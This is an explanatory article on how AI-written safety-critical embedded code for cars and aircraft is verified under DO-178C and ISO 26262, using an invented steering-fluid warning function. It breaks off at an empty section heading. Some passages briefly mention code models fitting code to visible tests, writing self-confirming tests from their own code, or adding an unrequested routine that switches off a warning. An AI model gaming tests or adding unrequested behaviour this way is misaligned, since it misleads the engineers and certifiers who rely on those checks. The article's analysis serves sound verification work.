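# Verifying AI-written safety-critical embedded software

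## Safety-critical embedded software and how AI came to write it

Safety-critical embedded software is code that runs inside a vehicle, aircraft or other machine and can injure or kill someone if it goes wrong. It controls how hard an electric motor assists the steering, when the brakes release a skidding wheel and how far a control surface on a wing moves. For decades engineers wrote this code by hand or generated it from diagrams, using tools that turn the same diagram into the same code each time. Language models now write some of it too, and their code has to meet the same demands, which come from the machines it runs on.

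### What an embedded controller does

*Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) defines embedded systems as specialised computing units that combine hardware and software to perform dedicated functions under strict resource, timing and safety constraints. In a vehicle, the usual unit is the electronic control unit (ECU), a small computer with far less memory than a phone. It reads sensors that measure things like wheel speed or fluid level, and sends commands to actuators such as motors, valves and lamps. A modern vehicle contains nearly 200 million lines of code on average, according to the French parts supplier Valeo (2026). Much of that code has nothing to do with steering or brakes.

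An ECU works in cycles. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scania trucks in which a scheduler calls each software module every 10 milliseconds. The module reads the current values from a shared store, performs its computation, writes the results back and stops until the next call. Its code contains no recursion, and every loop has a fixed limit, so every call ends.

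The code also has to finish on time. Its worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on its actual processor, over every possible input and internal state. If ten modules share a 10-millisecond cycle, their worst-case times must add up to no more than 10 milliseconds. A low average is not enough. If a steering module normally finishes in 2 milliseconds but takes 15 once an hour, it misses a deadline every hour, and the motor runs on an old command for that cycle.

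### A warning lamp with two faults

This example is invented but modelled on the Scania modules. A truck loses its steering assistance when the steering fluid runs out, so the driver needs a warning beforehand. Fluid sloshes in bends, and the sensor may briefly report a low level when there is plenty in the tank. The engineers therefore want a delay before the warning lamp comes on. They write a single requirement, a statement of what the software must do, usually in ordinary language: "When the steering fluid has been low for 3 seconds, the warning shall be on."

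At one call every 10 milliseconds, 3 seconds is 300 calls. A code model (a language model, alone or run as an agent with tools, that writes software) receives the requirement and returns this function in C:

```c
static uint8_t low_cycles = 0;

void fluid_warning_step(void)            /* called every 10 ms */
{
    fluid_t level = read_fluid_sensor(); /* LOW, OK or NOT_AVAILABLE */
    if (level == LOW) {
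        if (low_cycles < 300) { low_cycles++; }
    } else {
        low_cycles = 0;
    }
    set_warning(low_cycles >= 300);
}
```

The design is sensible. Each low reading adds one to a counter, any other reading resets it to zero, and the lamp lights once the counter reaches 300.

The counter never reaches 300 because its type, `uint8_t`, is a whole number stored in 8 bits, which can hold only values from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 brings it back to 0. When the fluid is low, the counter climbs for about two and a half seconds, drops to zero and starts again, so the lamp is still dark when the steering goes heavy.

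Engineers call a defect in the code a fault, and the wrong behaviour it causes when the code runs a failure. This fault is in the truck when it leaves the factory, but the failure occurs only when the fluid runs low, which may be after many kilometres of normal driving.

This fault is relatively easy to catch. With the right warnings switched on, many compilers will report that an 8-bit number is always less than 300. A tester who holds the sensor at LOW for 3 seconds and checks the lamp will also find it, as will an attentive reviewer who knows C. Changing the type to `uint16_t`, which counts to 65,535, fixes it.

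The repaired function still has a bug. The sensor can return a third value, NOT_AVAILABLE, when its signal is missing, and the `else` branch treats this value the same as OK. Suppose a loose connector makes one reading drop out every two seconds. The counter climbs to 199, then the missing reading resets it to zero. As long as this continues, the driver gets no warning, even though the fluid is low the whole time.

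Engineers could disagree about whether this second defect breaks the requirement. One could argue that the lamp should have been on because the fluid had been low for 3 seconds. Another could argue that the software met the requirement as written because it never received 3 seconds of low readings. The wording is ambiguous because nobody was thinking about missing readings when they wrote it.

Verification means showing that software meets its stated requirements, and the repaired function would pass any ordinary test derived from the requirement here. Validation means checking whether the requirements themselves are right, and these fail to cover missing readings. The engineers need to add a requirement for that case, and reading the C code won't show them which one is right for the truck. They could hold the counter where it is, but then the driver isn't told if the sensor dies completely.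 Counting a missing reading as low avoids that problem but causes false alarms whenever a cable fails. A third option is a separate lamp for a broken sensor, in which case somebody has to decide how long the signal must be gone before the lamp lights.

A human programmer could have produced either fault, but they are found differently. The small counter is visible in the code alone, while the flickering sensor is found only if a person or a tool checks what happens when a cable works loose on the road. In practice, how hard anyone has to look depends on the function's safety level, the grade that sets how strict the checks are.

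### From completing lines to doing tasks

A language model takes a stretch of text, computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds it and repeats the process. Source code is text, so a model trained on enough of it can continue a program. The first widely used products did this inside the programmer's editor. With GitHub Copilot, introduced in 2021, the programmer typed the beginning of a line and the tool proposed the rest. The programmer accepted the proposal or kept typing, so somebody at least glanced at every line. Chat models then let people ask for a whole function in a sentence or two.

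The larger change came when developers connected the model to the tools programmers use. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes an early automotive case at the Technical University of Munich, in which a model wrote adaptive cruise control, the function that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. An engineer supplied a specification containing the inputs and outputs, mathematical conditions on them, and a structured description of the system's intended behaviour. The model wrote C++ code, and a program then checked that the main function was in the right place, compiled the code, ran a static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) and ran unit tests. Whenever a check failed, the model received a report and tried again. Code that passed went on to a driving simulator for further rounds.

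In that set-up, Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of failed unit tests from the model so that it could not fit its code to individual tests. They recognized that a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. Yet their framework describes software as being in a "safe state" once it has passed the static and simulated checks, which cannot guarantee that it is safe. Code that mishandles the flickering sensor would still reach the "safe state" unless the simulation included one.

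The models in that experiment date from 2024. Kirchner and Knoll chose one with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own machines, because carmakers do not like to send their code outside. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026), whose team included several people from Volvo Group, tested six models of similar age, including GPT-4, on four safety-related driving tasks and catalogued the most frequent faults for human reviewers. Current models are much stronger, so the failure rates of these older ones are a poor guide to code written today, but the loop of writing, checking and revising is still in use.

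By early 2026 companies were extending their use of AI to write embedded software. Sun and Staron interviewed ten senior experts at four firms that make embedded products, in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. Some firms were moving from a single assistant to pipelines in which different agents implement, compile, test and deploy code. An engineer at the electronics company found that a model "becomes much better" once it has access to the compiler. Teams were also writing instruction files that told the agents about timing constraints and hardware dependencies, which a human colleague would have learned on the job. They still kept people in charge of the result. One participant at the machinery company said that a developer cannot simply take the code and has to rewrite it.

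Interviewees also described a problem specific to this field. The same request can produce different code on different runs, or after the supplier updates the model, but a manufacturer may have to support a product for ten years and account for every line of its code.

### Use in cars and aircraft at the end of 2026

Most of what is public about adoption comes from the companies themselves, and carmakers have made the largest claims. On GM's 28 April earnings call (GM, 2026), its chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that AI generates nearly 90% of the code its autonomy team writes. The team is working on a version of Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system, that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that this version is due in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ. The figure is for a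 product still in development, and the code an autonomy team writes can include simulators, test scripts and data tools that never enter a car. Barra's remark did not cover who reviews the code or how.

Joydip Saha, who manages the hands-free driving project at Stellantis, the group that owns Chrysler and Jeep, said that AI tools helped his team build the system for a Jeep Cherokee in six weeks, where a similar project used to take a year or even 18 months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The best thing that you can do for your career*, a report for Fortune, adds that nearly everyone at the company who described such a gain also described checking the AI's work. Saha test-drives every new build himself. He forbids engineers to use AI for the architecture, the overall division of the system into parts, less out of worry about the code than out of worry that "they will forget how to debug stuff" and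 that nobody will be able to explain it.

Suppliers, who write much of the software that carmakers install, report lower shares. In April, Valeo (2026) said that AI generated more than 35% of its code. It also listed agents that create test cases, propose fixes and help draft system requirements, so AI was by then helping to produce both the code and the material for checking it. Valeo made the announcement jointly with Google Cloud, which sells it the tools. Elsewhere Valeo applies the same figure to "certified code" without defining the term. Code that has passed a safety assessment is a much smaller class than all the code a company writes, and it has to meet stricter requirements.

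A pilot at AUMOVIO, the automotive supplier that split off from Continental in 2025, gives better evidence of daily practice than an earnings call because it recorded what developers did with an AI coding assistant. *Generation and Verification* (2026) reports on the pilot, in which developers used the assistant on the company's active C and C++ projects. It had one command to generate code and another to verify it. Developers used the verify command most, both on code they already had and on the assistant's output. They preferred a faster configuration, and did not fully trust the output even when it scored well. These results come from a pilot at one company.

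Aerospace companies have disclosed less. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes an in-house tool called Code Assistant, one of the company's more than 70 generative AI applications, as producing in moments software that once took days. Boeing does not say whether any of that software runs on aircraft. Airbus (2026) lists a coding assistant among the defence uses of on-premises models from the French company Mistral. The Stack's *Honeywell can put a man on the moon* reports that an executive at Honeywell, whose products include avionics, told an audience at the Farnborough air show that a development group of 4,000 had improved markedly since it began using generative AI for coding. These statements leave open whether any flight control computer runs AI-written code.

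Surveys add breadth but little evidence about AI-written safety-critical code. CEO Magazyn Polska's *Sztuczna inteligencja w motoryzacji. AI przyspiesza rozwój samochodów* (2026) reports that 35% of carmakers and suppliers use AI agents, but it does not single out agents that write code. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) cites a Stack Overflow poll in which 51% of professional developers reported using AI tools every day, a figure that groups people who build web pages with people who program brakes.

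Code models very likely write a substantial part of new automotive software at some large firms, including software for driving functions. It is not publicly known how much AI-written code already runs in safety-critical controllers in road vehicles or aircraft. AI4SDV, a European research project on AI-assisted vehicle software with more than 50 member companies and institutes, expects AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks in the long term. Fraunhofer IESE (2026), the German institute responsible for safety engineering in the project, considers the safety case the bottleneck. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Jan Reich, who heads the institute's safety engineering department, argues that a manufacturer gains little from faster coding if the evidence of safety arrives months after the code.

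A safety case for the steering-fluid function would have to give grounds for believing that the counter can reach 300 and that somebody has thought about the loose connector. Engineers and researchers disagree about where such grounds should come from when a code model wrote the software and a failure can kill. Some would rely on independent human reviewers, as the present rules largely do, and others on mathematical proof. A third group would have other AI systems check the code, and a fourth would restrict what the code can do so that its faults cannot cause much harm.

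## What aviation and automotive rules require before code may run

The main software standards for aircraft and cars predate code models, but they set out what a company must check and what evidence it must keep, whether an engineer or a model wrote the code. An aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), oversees this evidence before it certifies an aircraft. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while European authorities approve each new type of vehicle but rely heavily on the manufacturer's documents. The car industry's main standard is voluntary, though a company that ignored it would probably struggle to defend itself in court after an accident.

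### Safety levels in aviation

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow every part that applies. The European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the FAA's text as far as practicable. According to Holloway's *Explicate '78* (2015), complying with DO-178C's predecessor was the primary route to approval for airliner software for about two decades.

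Safety engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software malfunctioned, and the worst outcome sets the safety level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists each level's objectives and required test coverage. An objective is a result the company has to demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author of the work checks it.

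| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition in each decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Much higher crew workload, discomfort or minor injuries | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
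| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 | No coverage target |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No coverage target |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B: MC/DC, worked through below, and a check on any machine code that the compiler added and nobody can trace to the source code. The bigger difference is that Level A requires an independent checker for twelve more objectives. At Levels C and D, only quality assurance, which audits whether the team followed its plans, must be independent. Programmers may therefore review their own code at Level C, and Level D doesn't require code review.

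A Level A function written by a code model is still Level A and must meet the same objectives, because this grading does not depend on who or what wrote the code.

### From requirement to test

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer adapts the steering-fluid function to warn pilots of low hydraulic fluid, and the safety assessment puts it at Level B. The team first writes a set of plans. In one of them, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the team explains to the authority how it will meet each objective. The plans also name the methods and tools, so they would normally list a code model.

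The next step is to write two layers of requirements. A high-level requirement states what the software must do, such as "the warning shall be on when the fluid has been low for 3 seconds." Low-level requirements are detailed enough to program from. In this example, the software must add one to a count at each LOW reading, reset the count at any other reading, and turn the warning on when the count reaches 300. The programmer or the code model then writes C code from the low-level requirements.

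The team keeps a record that links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and links every piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers can use these links to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for. For example, if a code model added a routine that switched the warning off after ten minutes to avoid annoying the pilots, that routine would not be linked to any requirement, and the reviewer would have to ask why it was there.

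Reviewers check each layer against the one above. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, followed this process for a Level B system that steers drones away from other aircraft. They translated their high-level requirements into a formal model and searched it automatically for contradictions and gaps. They found a case in which the software identified a collision threat but made no avoiding manoeuvre, because the requirements did not state when a manoeuvre should begin or which threat took priority. They rewrote two requirements and added two more. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then checked all 16 using a checklist based on the DO-178C objectives. This was a university exercise without a full integration phase, but it shows that requirements can contain serious faults before anyone writes code.

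The low-level requirement for the hydraulic warning resets the count whenever the signal goes missing. A reviewer who compares the code with that requirement will find that they match. To catch the fault, someone has to look one level up and ask whether resetting the count serves the warning's purpose. If a code model drafted both the low-level requirements and the code, agreement between them would be even weaker evidence that the warning works as intended.

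After the reviews, the team runs tests, which it must derive from the requirements and not from the code. Some use normal inputs, such as the 3 seconds of LOW readings that would expose the 8-bit counter. Others, called robustness tests, use abnormal inputs such as a missing signal. To write a robustness test, the tester needs to know the right response. The requirements don't give it, so the tester asks the engineers. That works only if the tester thinks of a signal that drops out for an instant every two seconds, because a test that unplugs the sensor permanently and expects no low-fluid warning would pass.

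The team then measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. A code model can easily raise coverage by reading the code and writing a test for each untouched line. But such a test records what the code does, so it will pass whether or not the code is right, and any missing requirement will stay hidden.

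The objectives concern things an auditor can establish, such as whether a review took place or the tests reached the required coverage. None of them directly measures how safe or correct the software is. DO-178C leaves implicit the argument that links these activities to confidence in the software, so Holloway set out to make it explicit. Much of that confidence rests on long experience with code that people wrote or that generators produced from diagrams, and code models have no comparable record yet.

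Coding is also a small part of the work. At a company Umer describes, which develops Level A software for flight control computers, the five to ten programmers made up about a fifth of the engineering staff. The others wrote and clarified requirements, built test environments, tested, audited, controlled versions and prepared material for the authority. Even if a model wrote all the code instantly, most of the staff would have as much work as before.

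### MC/DC on one decision

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the strictest coverage target in DO-178C. Suppose the engineers resolve the missing-signal question by having the warning turn on when the sensor fails, and decide that low fluid should trigger the warning only while the hydraulic pump is running. The code now contains the decision "(A and B) or C", where A means the fluid has been low for 3 seconds, B means the pump is running, and C means the sensor has failed.

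Three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations. Testing all of them is easy here, but the number doubles with every added condition, and NASA's software engineering handbook advises MC/DC where the full set is impractical. For each condition, MC/DC needs two tests that differ in that condition alone and give different outcomes. Four tests are enough for this decision:

| Test | A: fluid low | B: pump running | C: sensor failed | Warning |
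|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the warning changes, so A can affect the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, gives four tests as the minimum for three conditions. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. Ten conditions would need at least 11, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

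Suppose the code should read "(A and B) or C", but the programmer types "(A or B) or C". Level B requires only that the tests make the whole expression true at least once and false at least once. One test with A and B true and another with everything false meet that requirement, and the faulty code gives the right answer in both. MC/DC on the faulty code also requires a test in which A alone is true. In that test the warning comes on when it should stay off, so the team finds the fault.

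A forgotten condition is harder to find. If the programmer leaves out the pump and writes "A or C", the code contains only two conditions, and three tests achieve full MC/DC. If the pump is running in all three, they all pass, but the warning will still wrongly come on with the pump off. Coverage tools examine only the code that exists, so finding an omission depends on a tester who works from the requirement and tries the case with the pump stopped. If the requirement omits that case, even that tester has no basis for testing it.

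### What the supplements add

DO-178C has supplements for techniques that its main text does not cover in detail. The FAA expects a company that uses one of these techniques to apply the relevant supplement together with DO-178C.

DO-331 covers development in which engineers express requirements or designs as models, often block diagrams that a computer can run. Simulating the model can replace some reviews. The FAA wants the company to name each objective it intends to meet this way and justify in detail why simulation is enough.

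DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to show that software has a given property for all inputs. A company can use a formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The company must still test the software on the real hardware.

DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, which means gathering evidence that engineers can trust it enough to skip a check of its output. DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification and how strict that qualification must be. According to AdaCore, which makes compilers and verification tools, DO-330 is separate from the DO-178C supplements because a tool vendor may want to use the same qualification process for customers in several industries.

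### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

The corresponding standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Engineers list the ways in which a function could misbehave, pair each with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
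|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure to the situation | E0: practically never | E4: more than about 10% of operating time |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid harm |

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a grade. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same grade: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum or any zero rating leaves the function under ordinary quality management.

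A steering motor that turns the wheels by itself at motorway speed scores S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, so the software that prevents it has to meet ASIL D. For the warning lamp, the hazard is a truck whose steering goes heavy in a bend without warning. Engineers might rate that S3 because the truck could cross into oncoming traffic, E3 because the situation takes up 1% to 10% of operating time, and C2 because at least 90% of drivers would hold the lane. These add up to 8, or ASIL B. Another team might expect fewer drivers to hold the lane, choose C3 and arrive at ASIL C.

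Exposure refers to the driving situation, not the chance that the software has a fault, so having a model write the code does not change the grade, just as in aviation. Designers can sometimes lower the grade of individual parts by splitting a function between independent components, a method called ASIL decomposition.

### Methods for each ASIL, and MISRA C

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. It follows much the same route as DO-178C, from requirements through design and code to tests, with traces between them. In place of counted objectives it has tables of methods, each marked "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended or "o" for no recommendation either way. These are some of the entries for checking individual software units:

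| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through (the author explains the code to colleagues) | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection (a formal review against set criteria) | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Coverage of each statement | ++ | ++ | + | + |
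| Coverage of each branch | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

A company may choose another suitable combination of methods, but it must justify its choice. This gives carmakers more freedom than aircraft makers, who must meet every objective at the assigned level. It also makes the assessor's judgment of the justification more important. NASA's handbook lists both ASIL D and the top aviation level among the grades that call for MC/DC.

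Part 6 also highly recommends, at every ASIL, that programmers use a restricted subset of their language. For C, the usual subset is MISRA C, a set of rules that prohibit or restrict legal but risky practices, such as mixing number types or letting a function call itself until memory runs out. Static analysers can check many of these rules automatically. A team that needs to break a rule can usually do so, but must record the reason.

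One MISRA rule prohibits conditions that always have the same result. The first version of the warning function, with its 8-bit counter, breaks this rule, and a MISRA checker would probably flag the line within seconds. A code model connected to the checker could then fix the counter's type without human help. The error with the missing sensor reading breaks no MISRA rule, because the rules concern the use of C, and code that resets a counter at the wrong moment can still be good C.

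### The code model as a tool in aviation

A code model that writes flight software is a development tool, and the rules on tools determine how much a company has to prove about the model itself. Under DO-178C, a company must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity, unless it verifies the tool's output. Rapita Systems applies the same criterion to automated checkers.

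A faulty compiler could introduce errors into every program it compiles, but companies seldom qualify compilers because they test the compiled program anyway. Some code generators are qualified instead. Ansys sells SCADE KCG with evidence for the strictest qualification level, so that its users can skip most of the review of the generated C.

How strict the qualification has to be depends on the software level and on the harm the tool could do. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*, by a training company, distinguishes tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software from tools that could only fail to detect one. The FAA circular matches these uses to five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

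| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Performs a check, and its result also justifies cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Performs a check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a code model writes the C code for the Level B hydraulic warning. The output goes into the aircraft, so the first row applies. If engineers review the code against the low-level requirements and the coding standard, trace it, test it and reach the required coverage, they have verified everything the model produced. The model then needs no qualification, whatever its release or supplier.

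If the company finds the model so reliable that it drops the code review, it needs TQL-2, which requires evidence of how the supplier specified, designed and tested the tool, at a rigour close to that of Level B flight software. The supplier of a language model probably could not provide this, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can trace to requirements. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) also points out that qualification expects predictable tools while AI gives probabilistic results, and asks if anyone can estimate how many errors an AI tool will miss. Charrier, who works for Wind River, a maker of operating systems for embedded computers, concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

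A code model that only checks code needs less qualification evidence than one that writes it. It falls under TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its results on software at the higher criticality levels also justify cutting other work. For TQL-5, the company states what the tool must do in its intended use and tests that it does so, without evidence of how the supplier built it. DO-178C also allows a tool to replace the independent human checker. On paper, then, a company would find it much easier to qualify a model to review Level A code than to write it, though it would still have to specify which faults the model must find and show that it finds them.

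### The code model as a tool in cars

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result by assessing each use of a tool on two factors. One is tool impact, which is whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. The rating is TI1 if a company can argue that it could not, and TI2 otherwise. A model that writes C for a vehicle is TI2, because wrong code can end up in the car.

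The other question concerns tool error detection: how confident is the company that it will prevent the tool's errors or catch them later? High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3. The two answers together determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: cannot cause or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
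| TI2: can cause or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The company must qualify a tool rated TCL2 or TCL3, using methods that depend on the ASIL, but not one rated TCL1. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, the standard highly recommends either validating the tool against its own requirements or using one whose supplier developed it to a safety standard. Commercial language models are not developed to a safety standard. Validation would mean showing that the model writes correct code for every kind of request the company intends to make, and repeating this whenever the supplier updates the model.

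Since a code model is always TI2 in this use, its classification depends entirely on the later checks. In an invented example, a model leaves 100 faults in a body of code. Static analysis finds 60, inspectors find half of the remaining 40, and tests find 80% of the last 20. Four faults escape, so the checks have caught 96%. If the company drops the inspection, 40 faults reach the tests, eight escape, and the detection rate falls to 92%. If the company keeps the inspection but lets the model write the tests after reading its own code, and those tests find only 20% of the last 20 faults, 16 escape and the rate is 84%.

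The model and its code are identical in all three cases. ISO 26262 gives no percentage for high confidence, so the company must argue for TD1 and an assessor must judge the argument. If the rating is in doubt, the standard calls for a cautious choice. Many teams would probably claim TD1 for the first process, even though four faults in an ASIL D steering system's software could still kill someone.

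An overall rate also hides differences between kinds of fault. Almost any set of checks will find the 8-bit counter fault, so TD1 is reasonable for faults like it. The flickering-sensor fault passes static analysis, a review against the written requirement and every test derived from that requirement, so faults of that kind should be rated TD3, even for the same model in the same company. The arithmetic above also assumes that each check finds its usual share of the faults that earlier checks missed, which may be wrong if the remaining faults are hard for every check to find.

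Under either standard, a company may use an unqualified code model even for software at the top safety level, if it makes all the other checks and those checks work. It cannot skip any of them by claiming that the model is good.

### What regulators have said about AI tools

EASA (2026) gave the clearest statement from a regulator in a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. It wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA says it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers all AI-based tools that approved organisations use. The paper is not binding, but it confirms that EASA intends to apply the existing logic to AI.

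Taken literally, the word "independently" makes EASA's condition stricter than DO-178C, which does not require an independent code review at Level C. An engineer who generates Level C code with a model and then reviews it alone might therefore have to qualify the model. That depends largely on whether the engineer or the model counts as the author, which EASA's paper does not settle. If the model is the author, the engineer who prompted it could be the independent checker, but if the model is only a tool, the engineer is the author and someone else has to check the code.

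American guidance leans towards the second reading. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, whose first version dates from 2024, tells the industry to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer rather than a human, because a machine cannot bear responsibility. It acknowledges that the FAA's existing documents were not written with AI-assisted development in mind, but considers them general enough to apply. Companies remain responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The FAA also gives high priority to research on language models for software development, testing and requirements tracing, because people make mistakes in these tasks too, but it warns that a model's output may be made up or fail to meet some criteria.

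The FAA does not appear to have published a policy specifically on AI-written airborne code. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's own employees and contractors.

More specific rules are in preparation. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 22440, covers functional safety and AI systems across industries. In *AI-based Tooling*, ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, singles out the draft's Appendix C, on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard was still a draft in June 2026, so for now a company has to classify its code model under the older rules.

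### Rules for machine learning inside the product

Most new AI rules for aircraft and cars cover learned components that run in the finished product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway in a camera image, rather than AI-written code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that DO-178C fits learned components badly because it assumes a design that people can read and source code that they can trace to requirements, while the details of a learned component come from its training data. People can read, trace and test a language model's C code as they would any other C, so the ordinary software rules apply.

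ARP6983/ED-324 is the joint American and European standard for learned components in aviation. Its first issue covers only components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but by June 2026 ELISA gave the planned date as the end of the year. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI elements in road vehicles.

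EASA opened a consultation on its first AI rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that learn from data. EASA will address generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its broader AI guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and highly automated operations, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A company that uses AI only to write conventional flight software would still rely on DO-178C and DO-330.

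## Why faults get harder to find as code models improve

Both DO-178C and ISO 26262 rely on later checks to catch a code model's faults. A better model makes fewer faults, but the checks arguably catch a smaller share of them. Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and one that does so only in rare circumstances can survive any test a company could afford. The checks and the improvements in the models both first remove the faults that are easiest to find. Most of the remaining faults would then be hard to find, and a review that used to catch most faults may catch fewer than half.

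### How long a test has to run

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and testers draw their inputs at random from the same range. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) applies this formula to AI-written code: if a program fails on one input in 10,000, then 1,000 tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time.

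Engineers often ask for 95% confidence, meaning that a program with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n is roughly 3/p. Showing that a program fails on no more than one input in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 passes in a row. If a single test fails, the team has to fix the fault and start counting again.

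The same rule works for hours of operation:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A thousand test rigs running side by side would shorten the last figure to 340 years.

In their classic 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. Slow systems are an exception. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. The exception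 doesn't cover flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, or the steering-fluid function, which runs 100 times a second.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000.

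The developer's record on past projects can add some confidence. If a method has succeeded on all of n similar projects, the same kind of calculation puts the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, far below the certainty that flight software needs. The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and a company would find that assumption hard to defend if its supplier had just replaced the code model.

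### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ applies

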